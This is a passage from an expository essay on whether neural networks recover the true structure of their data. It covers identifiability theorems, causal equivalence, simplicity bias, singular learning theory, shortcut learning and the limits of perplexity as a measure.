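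Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without assumptions about both the method and the data. The simplest case of their argument uses a rotation. Suppose two independent factors, *z*₁ and *z*₂, produce each image, and both follow the standard normal distribution. Define two new variables by rotating the old ones by 45 degrees:

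*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2.

The new variables are also independent and standard normal. A world in which *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the real factors, and rendering first undoes the rotation, would therefore produce the same images with the same frequencies. But changing *z*₁ alone changes both *u*₁ and *u*₂, so a representation that separates the factors of one world mixes those of the other. A method that uses only the images therefore cannot be right in both worlds.

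The proof extends this to almost any independent factors with continuous distributions. It stretches each factor until it follows a normal distribution, rotates the results, and then reverses the stretching. Infinitely many rotations work, so there are infinitely many rival sets of factors.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the theorem holds even with infinite data. It adds that real images may have structure that the theorem doesn't account for, and that a method might naturally favour the true factors over the alternatives.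 Success on a particular dataset therefore remains possible, even though the theorem rules out a guarantee for arbitrary data.

### Recovering the hidden state from pairs of observations

The impossibility proof concerns isolated images. Pairs of images taken close together in time contain more information, because they also show how the hidden variables change. The training method LeJEPA uses such pairs to train an encoder, a network that turns each image into a short list of numbers. It trains the encoder to give the two images in a pair similar encodings. It also requires the encodings as a whole to follow a standard normal distribution, which stops the encoder from giving every image the same encoding.

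Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that under certain conditions every encoder with the lowest possible loss recovers the hidden variables up to a rotation or reflection. The hidden variables must be independent and standard normal, and each must change according to

*z*′ = ρ*z* + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where *z*′ is the later value, η is fresh normal noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the earlier and later values. The encodings must also contain as many numbers as there are hidden variables.

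The proof depends on how quickly different features of the hidden state lose their correlation over time. If ρ is 0.9, a hidden variable *z* has a correlation of 0.9 between the two images. Its quadratic feature, *z*² − 1, has a correlation of only 0.9², or 0.81, and its cubic feature has 0.9³, or 0.73. An encoding whose variance is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855. Any nonlinear part makes the paired encodings less alike and raises the loss, so the best encoder is linear. The encodings must also have a standard normal distribution, which leaves only rotations and reflections.

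This removes many of the rivals that isolated images allow. For example, one can twist a two-dimensional normal distribution into a spiral by rotating each point through an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The distribution of single points stays the same, but the twist moves some nearby points further apart, which changes the distribution of pairs. Pairs can't rule out a rotation of all points by the same angle, because it preserves every distance. A linear probe can easily undo this rotation, but someone who wants a separate number for each factor would still count it as a failure.

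Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for worlds whose hidden variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time, and change by adding independent noise. In these worlds, a linear encoding is guaranteed only if the variables are normally distributed. They admit that no one can tell from observations alone whether the real world's hidden variables are normal.

Their test with Reacher, a simulated arm with a shoulder joint and a wrist joint, shows how much the method of data collection can matter. The hidden state is the two joint angles, and the encoder sees only small pictures of the arm. The researchers drew the angles from the distribution that the theorem requires in one condition, and took them from recordings of a trained controller moving the arm in the other. Each condition used the same arm, the same rendering software and 100,000 pairs of pictures. The scores below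 are R², the share of variance that a linear function accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below zero is worse than always guessing the average.

| Source of the training pairs | Predicting the encoding from the angles | Predicting the shoulder angle from the encoding | Predicting the wrist angle from the encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, ρ = 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 (both joints together) | 0.95 (both joints together) |
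| Controller, 1 frame apart | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| Controller, 8 frames apart | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Controller, 64 frames apart | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The proof helps explain this pattern. When the pictures are one frame apart, the arm has hardly moved and ρ is about 0.999. A quadratic feature then has a correlation of about 0.998, so the loss barely penalises distortion. When the pictures are further apart, the main problem is how the controller moved the arm. It kept the wrist near two positions, so the wrist's positions were far from normally distributed, and it moved the wrist and shoulder at different rates.

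Because the recordings violated several assumptions, the experiment can't show which violation did the most harm. The researchers also scored every encoder on arm positions from the normal distribution, which put the encoders trained on the controller's recordings at a disadvantage. The low scores don't show that the recordings lacked the necessary information, because another method might do better with the same recordings. The LeJEPA theorems apply to encoders that minimise one particular loss, whereas the orbit result applies to every possible learner.

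### Why the actions have to vary

A robot's model must also predict how the robot's actions change the hidden state. Suppose the next state is *Az* + *Ba* plus noise, where *z* is the current state and *a* is the action. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) ask when training can recover both the state and the effect of the action in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*.

No amount of data can settle which model is true if the action always depends on the state in the same way. Suppose whoever collected the data always chose *a* = *z*. If *A* is 0.5 and *B* is 0.3, the next state is 0.8*z* on average. It is also 0.8*z* on average if *A* is 0.8 and *B* is 0, in which case the action has no effect. The two models fit the data equally well, but if the robot tries *a* = −*z*, the first predicts 0.2*z* and the second still predicts 0.8*z*.

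A little randomness in the actions makes the effect identifiable, but only barely. Suppose the action varies around its usual value with variance σ², and a model's prediction is wrong by *k* times the deviation. Its mean squared error on the training data is *k*²σ². If the robot later varies its actions with variance 1, the error rises to *k*², which is 1/σ² times as large. With σ = 0.1, an error too small to notice in training becomes 100 times larger. Zhang and colleagues prove that models with this flaw exist, but not that training will always find one.

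Their positive result extends the LeJEPA theorem. In a linear world with normal noise, and with images that determine the hidden state completely, every model with the lowest possible loss recovers both the state and the effect of actions, up to one shared rotation or reflection. This requires two conditions:

- The action must vary in every direction even when the state is known.
- The least predictable hidden variable must be more predictable than any nonlinear feature could be. If the current state and action account for 90% of the variance of one variable's next value, they can account for up to 0.9², or 81%, of the variance of a nonlinear feature. A second variable that is only 50% predictable could then lose its place in the encoding to that feature.

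The predictability condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, since errors in the simulations changed smoothly as the worlds crossed the boundary between meeting and violating it. The simulations also confirmed that varied actions matter. When the action depended entirely on the state, the models predicted the results of the usual actions accurately and those of other actions badly. Greater variation in the actions reduced these errors, and plans based on the models ended closer to their goals.

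Varied actions are still not enough if something hidden influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose a doctor gives a drug mainly to patients who look frail, but the records don't mention frailty. A model trained on these records may correctly predict that patients who receive the drug do worse, even if the drug helps them. Kori and Russo explain that a prediction based on an action describes the action's effect only under further conditions, for example if the action is chosen at random or if nothing unrecorded influences both the action and the outcome.

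### Causal graphs that observation cannot separate

The same difficulty arises with only two variables. Suppose *X* causes *Y*. *X* follows the standard normal distribution, and *Y* = 0.6*X* + *E*, where *E* is independent normal noise with variance 0.64. *Y* then has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Now suppose *Y* causes *X*, with *Y* standard normal and *X* = 0.6*Y* + *E*′, where *E*′ is independent normal noise with the same variance as *E*. In both cases the two variables are normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.6, so their joint distribution is identical. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) gives formulas that reverse any linear relationship with normal noise in this way.

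An intervention distinguishes the two cases. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) formally defines an intervention as replacing the equation that normally determines a variable with a fixed value. If someone sets *X* to 2, *Y* will average 1.2 if *X* causes *Y*, but 0 if *Y* causes *X*. Selecting the cases in which *X* happens to be 2 would give an average *Y* of 1.2 either way.

A hidden common cause could also produce the correlation. In that case, setting *X* would leave *Y* unchanged, just as it would if *Y* caused *X*. The experimenter would also have to set *Y* to tell these two possibilities apart.

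For larger systems, researchers draw causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Verma and Pearl's *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (1990) gave a criterion for when two such graphs are equivalent. As *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) restates it, two graphs are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures, which are places where arrows from two unconnected variables meet at a third. Without further assumptions, observations of all the variables can identify the class of equivalent graphs but not the graph within it.

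The graphs *X* → *Z* → *Y*, *X* ← *Z* ← *Y* and *X* ← *Z* → *Y* form one such class. In each of them, *X* and *Y* are correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of *Z*. Setting *Z* separates all three:

| Graph | Does setting *Z* change *X*? | Does setting *Z* change *Y*? |
|---|---|---|
| *X* → *Z* → *Y* | No | Yes |
| *X* ← *Z* ← *Y* | Yes | No |
| *X* ← *Z* → *Y* | Yes | Yes |

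Observation can sometimes reveal the direction of an arrow. In *X* → *Z* ← *Y*, *X* and *Y* are independent overall but become related among cases with the same *Z*. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting. They may be unrelated among cars in general, but if a car won't start and its tank is full, a flat battery becomes more likely. None of the three graphs in the table produces this pattern.

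An assumption can also take the place of an intervention. *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances* (2012) proves that observations determine the whole graph of a linear system with normal noise if the noise has the same variance in every equation. Suppose *X* and the noise in *Y* = 0.6*X* + *E* both have variance 1, so *Y* has variance 1.36. A model with the arrow reversed would need noise variances of 1.36 and about 0.74, which are unequal and so violate the assumption. Data can contradict this assumption, as in the earlier example, where the noise variances are 1 and 0.64 in either direction, but data that fit the assumption do not prove it. Comparing data from different environments can also narrow the choice, since a change in environment may act like an intervention.

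### Underdetermination

Incompatible theories can fit the same evidence equally well, which philosophers of science call the underdetermination of theory by evidence. Locatello and colleagues give a statistical version of this problem, in which infinitely many models can generate the same distribution of observations and any of them could be the true causal model.

Sometimes theories fit all the evidence collected so far, but an experiment could tell them apart. The two orbital laws and the reversed causal arrows are examples. In other cases, no possible observation could distinguish the theories. In Newton's mechanics, for instance, a universe at rest and the same universe drifting through space at a constant velocity would look identical to everyone inside it.

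If true structure includes only what affects some prediction, a network can't be wrong about the drift, because the drift affects none. It can be wrong about the orbital law, which affects the prediction for an object released at radius 2. A scientist who suspects such an error can run that experiment, but a network trained on a fixed dataset can learn only from the experiments people chose to include.

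### Sufficient evidence does not guarantee success

Even when the evidence determines the true state, training may not recover it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) show this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* using CartPole, a simulated cart that must swing up a pole and balance it. The systems they trained included LeWM, which extends the LeJEPA approach to actions.

A single picture of the cart shows its position but not its velocity. When LeWM received one picture at a time, a probe trained to read velocity from its encodings made errors about 130% as large as those of a control probe trained on shuffled answers. With three successive pictures, which are enough to work out the velocity, the figure fell to about 10%. When the researchers supplied the true velocities along with the pictures, it was about 1%. The main obstacle in this case was missing evidence, and adding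 it removed most of the error.

They then replaced the pictures with the exact state of the system, scrambled by zero to three layers of a fixed mathematical function. The function was invertible, so scrambling lost no information. LeWM nevertheless made worse predictions with each added layer, and it could swing up the pole only with zero or one layers. CartPole doesn't satisfy the assumptions of the LeJEPA theorems, so this result doesn't contradict them. But the failures can't be due to missing information about the state, which leaves the loss, the network's design and the training process as possible causes.

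## Does training's preference for simple solutions lead it to the true one?

Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. The main reason to hope that training finds the true solution is that neural networks seem to have a simplicity bias, an inductive bias towards solutions that are simple by some stated measure. The argument is that training favours simple solutions and the world's rules are simple, so training tends towards those rules. In the addition example, a learner that prefers short descriptions would choose the carrying rule over the table.

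Training must prefer some solutions to others, because large networks can fit almost anything and still do well on new data. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang, Bengio and others gave the pictures in a standard training set random labels. Ordinary image networks still fitted the labels almost perfectly. With the correct labels, the same networks also did well on new pictures. A network that can fit any labels must have many ways to fit the correct ones and still fail on new pictures. Training avoided these even without the usual measures against overfitting, such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

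For linear regression, mathematicians can prove what the preference is. If there are more weights than examples, gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose the only training example has inputs (1, 2) and output 5. Gradient descent ends at the weights (1, 2), whose squares sum to 5. The weights (5, 0) also fit the example, but their squares sum to 25. If the true rule is "five times the first input", gradient descent has found the wrong solution, even though the true rule is simpler in the sense that it uses only one input.

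### Random networks mostly compute simple functions

Part of the preference exists before training starts, because random parameters produce some functions far more often than others. Consider a single neuron with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero and 0 otherwise. There are 16 ways to assign 0 or 1 to the four possible inputs. If *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* are independent standard normal numbers, the neuron gives the same output for all four inputs 55% of the time, compared with 12.5% if all 16 functions were equally likely. The function that outputs 1 only for (1, 1) appears 1.5% of the time.

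Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied this effect in whole networks of ReLU neurons that output yes or no for a row of binary inputs. They drew the parameters at random many times and recorded how often each function appeared. They measured a function's complexity by its compressed length in bits, *K̃*, using a Lempel-Ziv algorithm similar to those used for ZIP files. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2 to the power −*K̃*, so a function whose compressed length was 20 bits shorter than another's would appear about a million times as often. The distribution from which they drew the parameters made little difference.

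Suppose training picked at random among all the parameter settings that fit the data. The data would then rule out some functions but leave the relative odds of the others unchanged. If the true function were the shortest one that fits, training would favor it. But if a wrong function also fit and was 20 bits shorter, it would be about a million times more likely than the true one, and adding more examples that fit both would not change those odds.

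The match between these odds and a particular compression algorithm does not show which data the preference suits. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, therefore calls the finding only a starting point for an explanation. The preference may also depend on the type of neuron. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Teney and others that traces the preference to ReLU neurons. That work finds it close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

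### Short programs and small weights

The most general measure of the simplicity of a function *f* is its Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*f*), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *f* in some fixed programming language. Addition has low complexity because a few lines of code can add numbers of any length, whereas a program that gives a million random answers can't be much shorter than the list of answers.

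In 1964 Ray Solomonoff based a theory of prediction on this idea. A Solomonoff predictor combines the predictions of all possible programs. It gives each program of ℓ bits a starting weight of about 2 to the power −ℓ, then raises the weights of the programs that predict well. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the predictor's total loss, measured in bits, exceeds that of any program with this starting weight by at most ℓ. If the true rule takes 1,000 bits, the predictor loses at most 1,000 bits more than someone who knew the rule from the beginning. Over a million predictions, that averages at most 0.001 bits per prediction.

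This result does not prove that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth, for two reasons. First, any other set of positive starting weights gives the same kind of guarantee, with a smaller allowance for programs that start with more weight. The guarantee therefore depends on including the true program, and favouring short programs affects only the size of the allowance. Second, no computer can run the full method. Any predictor that a computer can run, including every real network, fails completely on some sequence that a computer can produce, such as the one that always continues with the bit to which the predictor gave the lower probability.

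Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, links program length to something that training affects directly, the size of the weights. The theorem is about looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers over and over, use a memory that grows, and can therefore run any program. Their weights must be multiples of a fixed step δ. Let *N*(*f*) be the smallest sum of squared weights with which such a network can compute *f*. Then, as *K*(*f*) grows without limit,

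*N*(*f*)/δ² ~ *K*(*f*) / log₂ *K*(*f*),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. If the shortest program had 2 to the power 20 bits, or about a million, the formula would give about 52,000 weights of the smallest nonzero size.

The proof translates networks into programs and programs into networks. A network with *m* nonzero weights becomes a program that lists the positions of those weights, using about log₂ *m* bits for each. To turn a program into a network, Musat stores the program's bits in the pattern of zero and nonzero entries of a large weight matrix, and adds a small circuit that reads the pattern and runs the program. Each nonzero weight also stores about log₂ *m* bits here, so both translations give the same formula, about *m* log₂ *m* bits for *m* nonzero weights.

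Weight decay pushes towards small weights, so the theorem gives a reason to expect weight decay to push towards short programs too. But the theorem describes the network with the smallest possible weights and doesn't show that gradient descent finds it. It also holds only in the limit of very complex functions, so we can't use it to determine which of two functions with programs of similar length needs the smaller weights. The theorem doesn't extend the result for random networks either. When Musat considered wider and wider looped transformers with independent random weights, either networks with small weights became vanishingly rare or almost none of the networks produced any output.

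### How singular learning theory weighs two solutions

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures a solution's simplicity by how many nearby parameter settings do almost as well. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains the theory with two small loss functions. The first is for a network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, when the correct output is always zero. For inputs of typical size 1, the loss is *a*²*b*², which is zero whenever *a* or *b* is zero. If *a* and *b* lie between −1 and 1, 5.6% of all settings have a loss below 0.0001. The second loss is *a*² + *b*², which is zero only when both parameters are zero, and only 0.008% of settings in the same range have a loss below 0.0001.

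In general, the share of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ as ε gets smaller. Near a particular solution, λ is called the local learning coefficient, and it measures how tightly the data constrain that solution's parameters. Each parameter that the data fix in the ordinary way adds 1/2 to λ, and a parameter that can change freely adds nothing. In the example, λ is 1 when the data fix both parameters and 1/2 when the loss is *a*²*b*².

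The theory describes Bayesian learning, which doesn't end at one solution but gives every parameter setting a weight. Let *n* be the number of examples, and let *L* be the average loss per example at the bottom of a basin, a region of parameter settings around a solution. A setting's weight is proportional to exp(−*n* × its loss). Settings within about 1/*n* of the minimum therefore have nearly the full weight of exp(−*nL*), while much worse ones have almost none. The share of settings that close to the minimum is roughly (1/*n*) to the power λ. Multiplying the two gives the weight of the whole basin:

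weight ≈ exp(−*nL*) × *n* to the power −λ.

The negative natural logarithm of this weight is the free energy,

*F* = *nL* + λ log *n*,

without smaller terms. The basin with the lower *F* has more weight, and the odds in its favour are exp(difference in *F*).

Suppose two solutions have the same loss, but λ is lower by 2 for one of them. The *nL* terms cancel and the difference in *F* is 2 log *n*, so the odds are *n*² to 1 in favour of the solution with the lower λ. That is 100 million to 1 with 10,000 examples, and a trillion to 1 with a million examples. If that solution is the wrong one, more data of the same kind only strengthen the preference for it.

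Now suppose the true solution's loss is 0.001 lower but its λ is 20 higher. Its advantage in loss is 0.001*n* and its disadvantage in simplicity is 20 log *n*.

| Examples (*n*) | 0.001*n* | 20 log *n* | Favoured solution | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 184 | Simple but wrong | 10⁷⁶ to 1 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 230 | Simple but wrong | 10⁵⁷ to 1 |
| 250,000 | 250 | 249 | True | 4 to 1 |
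| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 276 | True | 10³¹⁴ to 1 |

Training starts to prefer the true solution at about 250,000 examples. Before that, the preference for the wrong solution is substantial, and it grows until *n* reaches 20,000. The 250,000 figure is approximate. Watanabe's theorem covers basins that contain a perfect fit to the true distribution, so applying the formula to a basin with a higher loss goes slightly beyond the theorem. The loss on a real sample also varies by chance.

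A loss difference of 0.001 can come from very few examples. If a wrong solution gives the correct answer a probability of 1% where the true one gives it 99%, its loss on that example is about 4.6 higher. One such example in 4,600 is enough to make an average difference of 0.001. If the two solutions make the same predictions on every example, the difference is zero, and no amount of such data will reverse training's preference for the simpler, wrong one. The circular orbit is an extreme case, because the wrong law fits every recording of it as well as the true law does.

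### Does gradient descent make the same choice?

A Bayesian learner weighs all parameter settings at once. Gradient descent follows a single path from a random start, so it can settle in the first good basin it reaches, even if another has far more weight. Levine describes it as an open question whether gradient descent selects solutions the way a Bayesian learner would.

There are reasons to expect some connection between gradient descent and Bayesian inference. Gradient descent visits parameter settings in proportion to their Bayesian weights if it runs for long enough with the right amount of random noise added to every step. Ordinary training is also noisy, because it estimates each step from a small batch of examples, but this noise has a different pattern and training stops much earlier. Levine also cites Khan and Rue, who derive gradient descent and several other training methods as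 approximations of one Bayesian rule. In small networks, the estimated λ tends to jump when new internal structure forms.

The evidence from a larger model is mixed. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied the billion-parameter language model Pythia-1B at 154 points in its training. They intervened on the model to find the components it uses to match nested brackets. They also measured how steeply the loss rises around the parameters of each of the model's 144 components. When a component came to matter more to the predictions, the loss around its parameters usually became steeper too. The median correlation between these changes was 0.51, but much of it reflected a trend across the whole model. The measure closest to λ did not track the growth of a bracket-matching component after it had formed.

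Ji and colleagues also found that the standard method of estimating λ, at its usual settings, moved each weight by several times the weight's own size. This changed the model's predictions, so the method was no longer measuring the region around the solution. Even a perfect match between λ and internal mechanisms would not show whether gradient descent selects solutions as a Bayesian learner would. Testing that requires comparing rival solutions with different values of λ and counting how often training ends at each.

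The experiments with repeated runs suggest that any match between gradient descent and these odds is imperfect. If gradient descent followed odds such as 100 million to 1, the random seed would hardly ever affect which solution it found. But D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that had nearly equal scores on ordinary pictures and unequal scores on distorted ones. The classifiers' solutions may have had almost the same λ, or the starting point may have determined which solution each run reached.

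For some simple networks, researchers can calculate the order in which gradient descent learns patterns. A two-layer linear network with suitably prepared inputs and very small starting weights learns each pattern linking inputs to outputs separately. If *s* is the strength of the pattern in the data and *a* is how much of it the network has learned, *a* changes at a rate proportional to *a*(*s* − *a*). So *a* stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly to *s*. A pattern twice as strong takes about half as long to appear. This preference for strong patterns clearly comes from gradient descent itself, but a strong pattern need not be part of the true structure.

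### Cows, camels and grass

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels. Most of the training pictures show cows on green grass or camels on beige sand, and a minority show the reverse. According to Lopez-Paz, such a network tends to quickly learn to call green pictures cows and beige ones camels, and then memorise the pictures that contradict this rule. Its training error is zero, but it misclassifies every new picture of a cow on sand or a camel on grass.

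Identifying cows by the grass behind them is a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data because of a regularity that fails elsewhere. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) discusses a version of this example in which 80% of the cow pictures have grass, and observes that the other 20% are enough to work out that grass isn't what makes something a cow. Training doesn't use the exceptions this way, because memorising an exception reduces the loss on it as effectively as learning what cows look like.

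In another well-known case, the training data contained no exceptions to the shortcut. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, they found that the agent had learned to move right, a simple rule that worked in all the training levels. Levine stresses that singular learning theory does not imply that training will favour the intended solution over such a shortcut.

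However, a network that relies on the background has to memorise more exceptions as the training set grows, while the rule for recognising a cow by its shape stays the same size. Eventually, the background rule and its exceptions may take more information to describe than the shape rule, and a simplicity bias would then favour the shape rule. Weight decay can favour a general rule even without new data, as in grokking, where a network memorises its examples first and generalises much later.

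### When more data change the solution

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this idea into a prediction of how much data it takes. They treat learning as compression. To send someone the labels of *N* pictures, one can first send a model and then correct its predictions. The total length is

model length + *N* × average correction per picture.

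A short model with long corrections is best when *N* is small. A longer model with shorter corrections becomes better once *N* exceeds the difference in model length divided by the difference in correction length per picture. As in singular learning theory, the advantage of the better-fitting model grows in proportion to the amount of data. But the penalty for complexity is fixed here, whereas in the formula for *F* it grows with log *n*.

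For example, suppose the shape rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the background rule but predicts every label. How many pictures it takes for the shape rule to become the better choice depends on how often the background rule is right.

| Pictures in which the background gives the right answer | Correction per picture | Pictures needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 13,900 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 21,300 |
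| 99% | 0.08 bits | 124,000 |
| 100% | 0 | No number is enough |

Marty and colleagues tested the prediction with handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as smaller or larger than 5, and each picture contained up to three clues: the digit's shape, its colour, and a small pattern of pixels, or watermark, along one edge. Colour was easy to learn but less reliable than shape. The watermarks could predict the label better than shape could, but they were harder to learn because there were many of them. The meaning of the colours and watermarks varied between groups of pictures, called environments, so neither clue would be reliable in a new environment.

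To estimate the length of a model that used one clue, the researchers shuffled the other clues and trained networks on increasing amounts of data. They then added up the networks' extra loss before mastering the clue, so a clue that takes few examples to learn counts as simple. They used these lengths to calculate where the best model should switch from one clue to another. Separately, they trained networks on the original pictures, then shuffled each clue in turn and measured how far accuracy fell to see which clue the networks used.

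The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across versions of the task. Networks switched from colour to shape with less data when colour was less reliable. The switch was gradual, and networks near the switching point used both clues, although the theory assumes that a model uses only one. The agreement is impressive, but simplicity here means how easily the same kind of network learns a clue, so the result can't show that networks prefer what is simple by an independent standard.

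More data can also lead a network away from the true structure, as it did in the watermark task. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the shape of the digit, but with more data they also learned the watermarks and relied on them instead, because this lowered the loss on pictures from the training environments. The true rule was therefore favoured only in an intermediate range of dataset sizes. Below that range, a simplicity bias did harm by favouring a shortcut, while above it the bias helped by working against a more complicated set of unreliable clues.

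The true solution had the lower loss in the example of the two basins, but this result shows that it does not always. If an unreliable clue adds information about the training labels, the solution with the lowest loss uses that clue, and enough data will favour that solution. Changing which examples count most in training can change which solution is favoured.

### A lower loss can go with more mistakes

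Training on more data can help only if a lower loss means a better solution, and outside the training distribution it may not. The usual loss for classifiers and language models is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so it depends on the model's confidence as well as its accuracy. In an example from Lopez-Paz with two possible answers, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 51% is right and has a loss of 0.67, while a model that gives it 49% is wrong and has a loss of 0.71. A model that gives it 1% is also wrong, but has a loss of 4.6.

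Suppose one model answers nine questions out of ten correctly with 99% confidence, and gives the correct answer to the tenth a probability of 1%. Its average loss is 0.47. A second model answers seven correctly with 90% confidence, and gives the correct answer to each of the other three a probability of 40%. Its average loss is 0.35, lower than the first model's, although it makes three times as many mistakes.

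*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković et al., 2026) maps the combinations of confidence and accuracy for which the less accurate model has the better perplexity. Perplexity, the usual score for language models, is the exponential of the average loss, so it ranks models in the same order as the loss does. The paper connects the problem with out-of-distribution inputs, where a model may make mistakes with the confidence it acquired on familiar data. Someone who used likelihood to choose between two solutions on unfamiliar data could therefore reject the more accurate one. Counting correct answers as well would reveal the problem in this example.

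### Simple in which language?

The step from "simple" to "true" also has a philosophical problem, because a rule's simplicity depends on how one writes it down. Of the two orbital laws, the gravity-like one has an acceleration of 1/*r*² and the spring-like one has an acceleration of *r*, so the spring-like law looks simpler. But someone who uses *u* = 1/*r* as the basic quantity would write the same laws as *u*² and 1/*u*, and might well think the gravity-like one simpler.

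The same thing can happen in training. In the regression example, gradient descent learned the weights (1, 2) from the inputs (1, 2) and the output 5, so it would predict 1 for the inputs (1, 0). Suppose the first input were recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres, making the training inputs (10, 2). The weights with the smallest sum of squares are now about (0.48, 0.10), and they predict 4.8 for the same new case, whose inputs are now (10, 0). The change of units added no information, but it brought the prediction close to 5, the value that the true rule gives. Levine notes a similar result for the coin game. If the agent's decision rule is linear, the way the coin's position is encoded determines whether the agent learns to follow the coin or to move right, and the random starting point has no influence.

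Counting parameters is also an unreliable way to measure simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(α*x*), which have only one adjustable number, α. For any number of suitably placed points, some value of α matches any pattern of yes and no labels.

Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity reply with the invariance theorem. Any universal programming language can run programs written in another if one adds an interpreter, so the length of the shortest program for a task differs between the two languages by at most a constant, whatever the task. If each language has a 500-bit interpreter for the other, no length changes by more than 500 bits. This hardly matters for a very long sequence of data, but it can matter a great deal when comparing two particular rules, because 500 bits correspond to a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰ in Solomonoff's weights. Sterkenburg adds that the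 constant can be as large as one likes, since one can design a language in which any chosen rule is short.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) defends the theory in another way. As Musat summarises the proposal, the relevant length is that of a program that can use all existing information, so the choice of language is no longer arbitrary. This fits a suggestion by Marty and colleagues that a network already trained on varied data needs less additional information to learn a complex but reliable feature. It also makes simplicity depend on a learner's history, so a shortcut might be even simpler for a network whose earlier data also contained it.

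### What a proof about simplicity can promise

Sterkenburg and colleagues also object that they know of no proof that a model will do well on new data because it is simple. The proofs about simplicity in classical learning theory concern a whole class of models. For example, if a model gets a fraction *q* of all examples wrong, the chance that it fits *n* random examples perfectly is (1 − *q*) to the power *n*, which is at most exp(−*qn*). There are about 2¹⁰⁰¹, or exp(694), programs of up to 1,000 bits. The chance that any of them is wrong on more than 1% of examples and still fits 100,000 random examples perfectly is therefore at most exp(694 − 1,000), or exp(−306), which is practically zero.

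If a program of 1,000 bits fits 100,000 examples, it will almost certainly do well on more examples of the same kind. This follows from how few programs are that short, and the proof doesn't assume that short programs are more likely to be true. Any other list of the same number of models would have the same guarantee, even if every model on it were extremely complicated, provided that someone fixed the list before seeing the data.

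There are also guarantees of this kind for networks. Musat derives one for looped transformers, which must have a low error rate if they have small weights and fit many examples. Other researchers have proved bounds for individual compressed networks that are tight enough to be informative, and present them as a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that such bounds are useful only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible by a scheme chosen in advance, and that this is an assumption about the data.

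The defenders are right that nobody has to assume the world is simple. Once a compressible model fits a large amount of data, the guarantee holds whatever the reason for the fit. But it covers only new examples from the same source. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass could satisfy it if nearly all the pictures from that source showed cows on grass, so the guarantee can't be used to distinguish that classifier from one that recognises cows by their shape.

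The defenders need an assumption about the world or the data to get from a good fit to the true structure, and Sterkenburg and colleagues review several. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes that we accept as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. He doesn't claim that anyone can ultimately justify this principle, only that induction needs some such starting point. Even if he is right, the network must prefer the same kind of simplicity that the laws have, and the change of units in the regression example shows how easily the two kinds can differ.

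Alternatively, people may make data simple when they collect, sort and label them. This could help explain good test scores without assuming anything about nature. But it gives less reason to think the simple solution is true, because a pattern that comes from how people collected the data may disappear when they collect them differently.

Batterman and Woodward argue for a more limited claim, that deep networks succeed on images because they are good at finding and using the statistical regularities of real photographs. These include patterns that recur at different scales. Researchers can test this claim for one kind of data at a time, which makes it more useful than a general appeal to simplicity. But grass is as much a regularity of photographs as the shape of a cow is, so a network well suited to photographs could still learn to identify cows by the grass around them.

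## How can researchers tell which model a network has learned?

Researchers can test a network on unusual inputs, such as a cow on sand, to find out whether it recognises cows by their shape or by the grass behind them. They can also look inside the network by using a probe to read a quantity from its internal activity, changing that activity and watching the output, or working out how its parts produce the answer. Board games and street maps are good places to try these methods because researchers know the true structure and can check their findings against it.

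### A board inside a network that saw only moves

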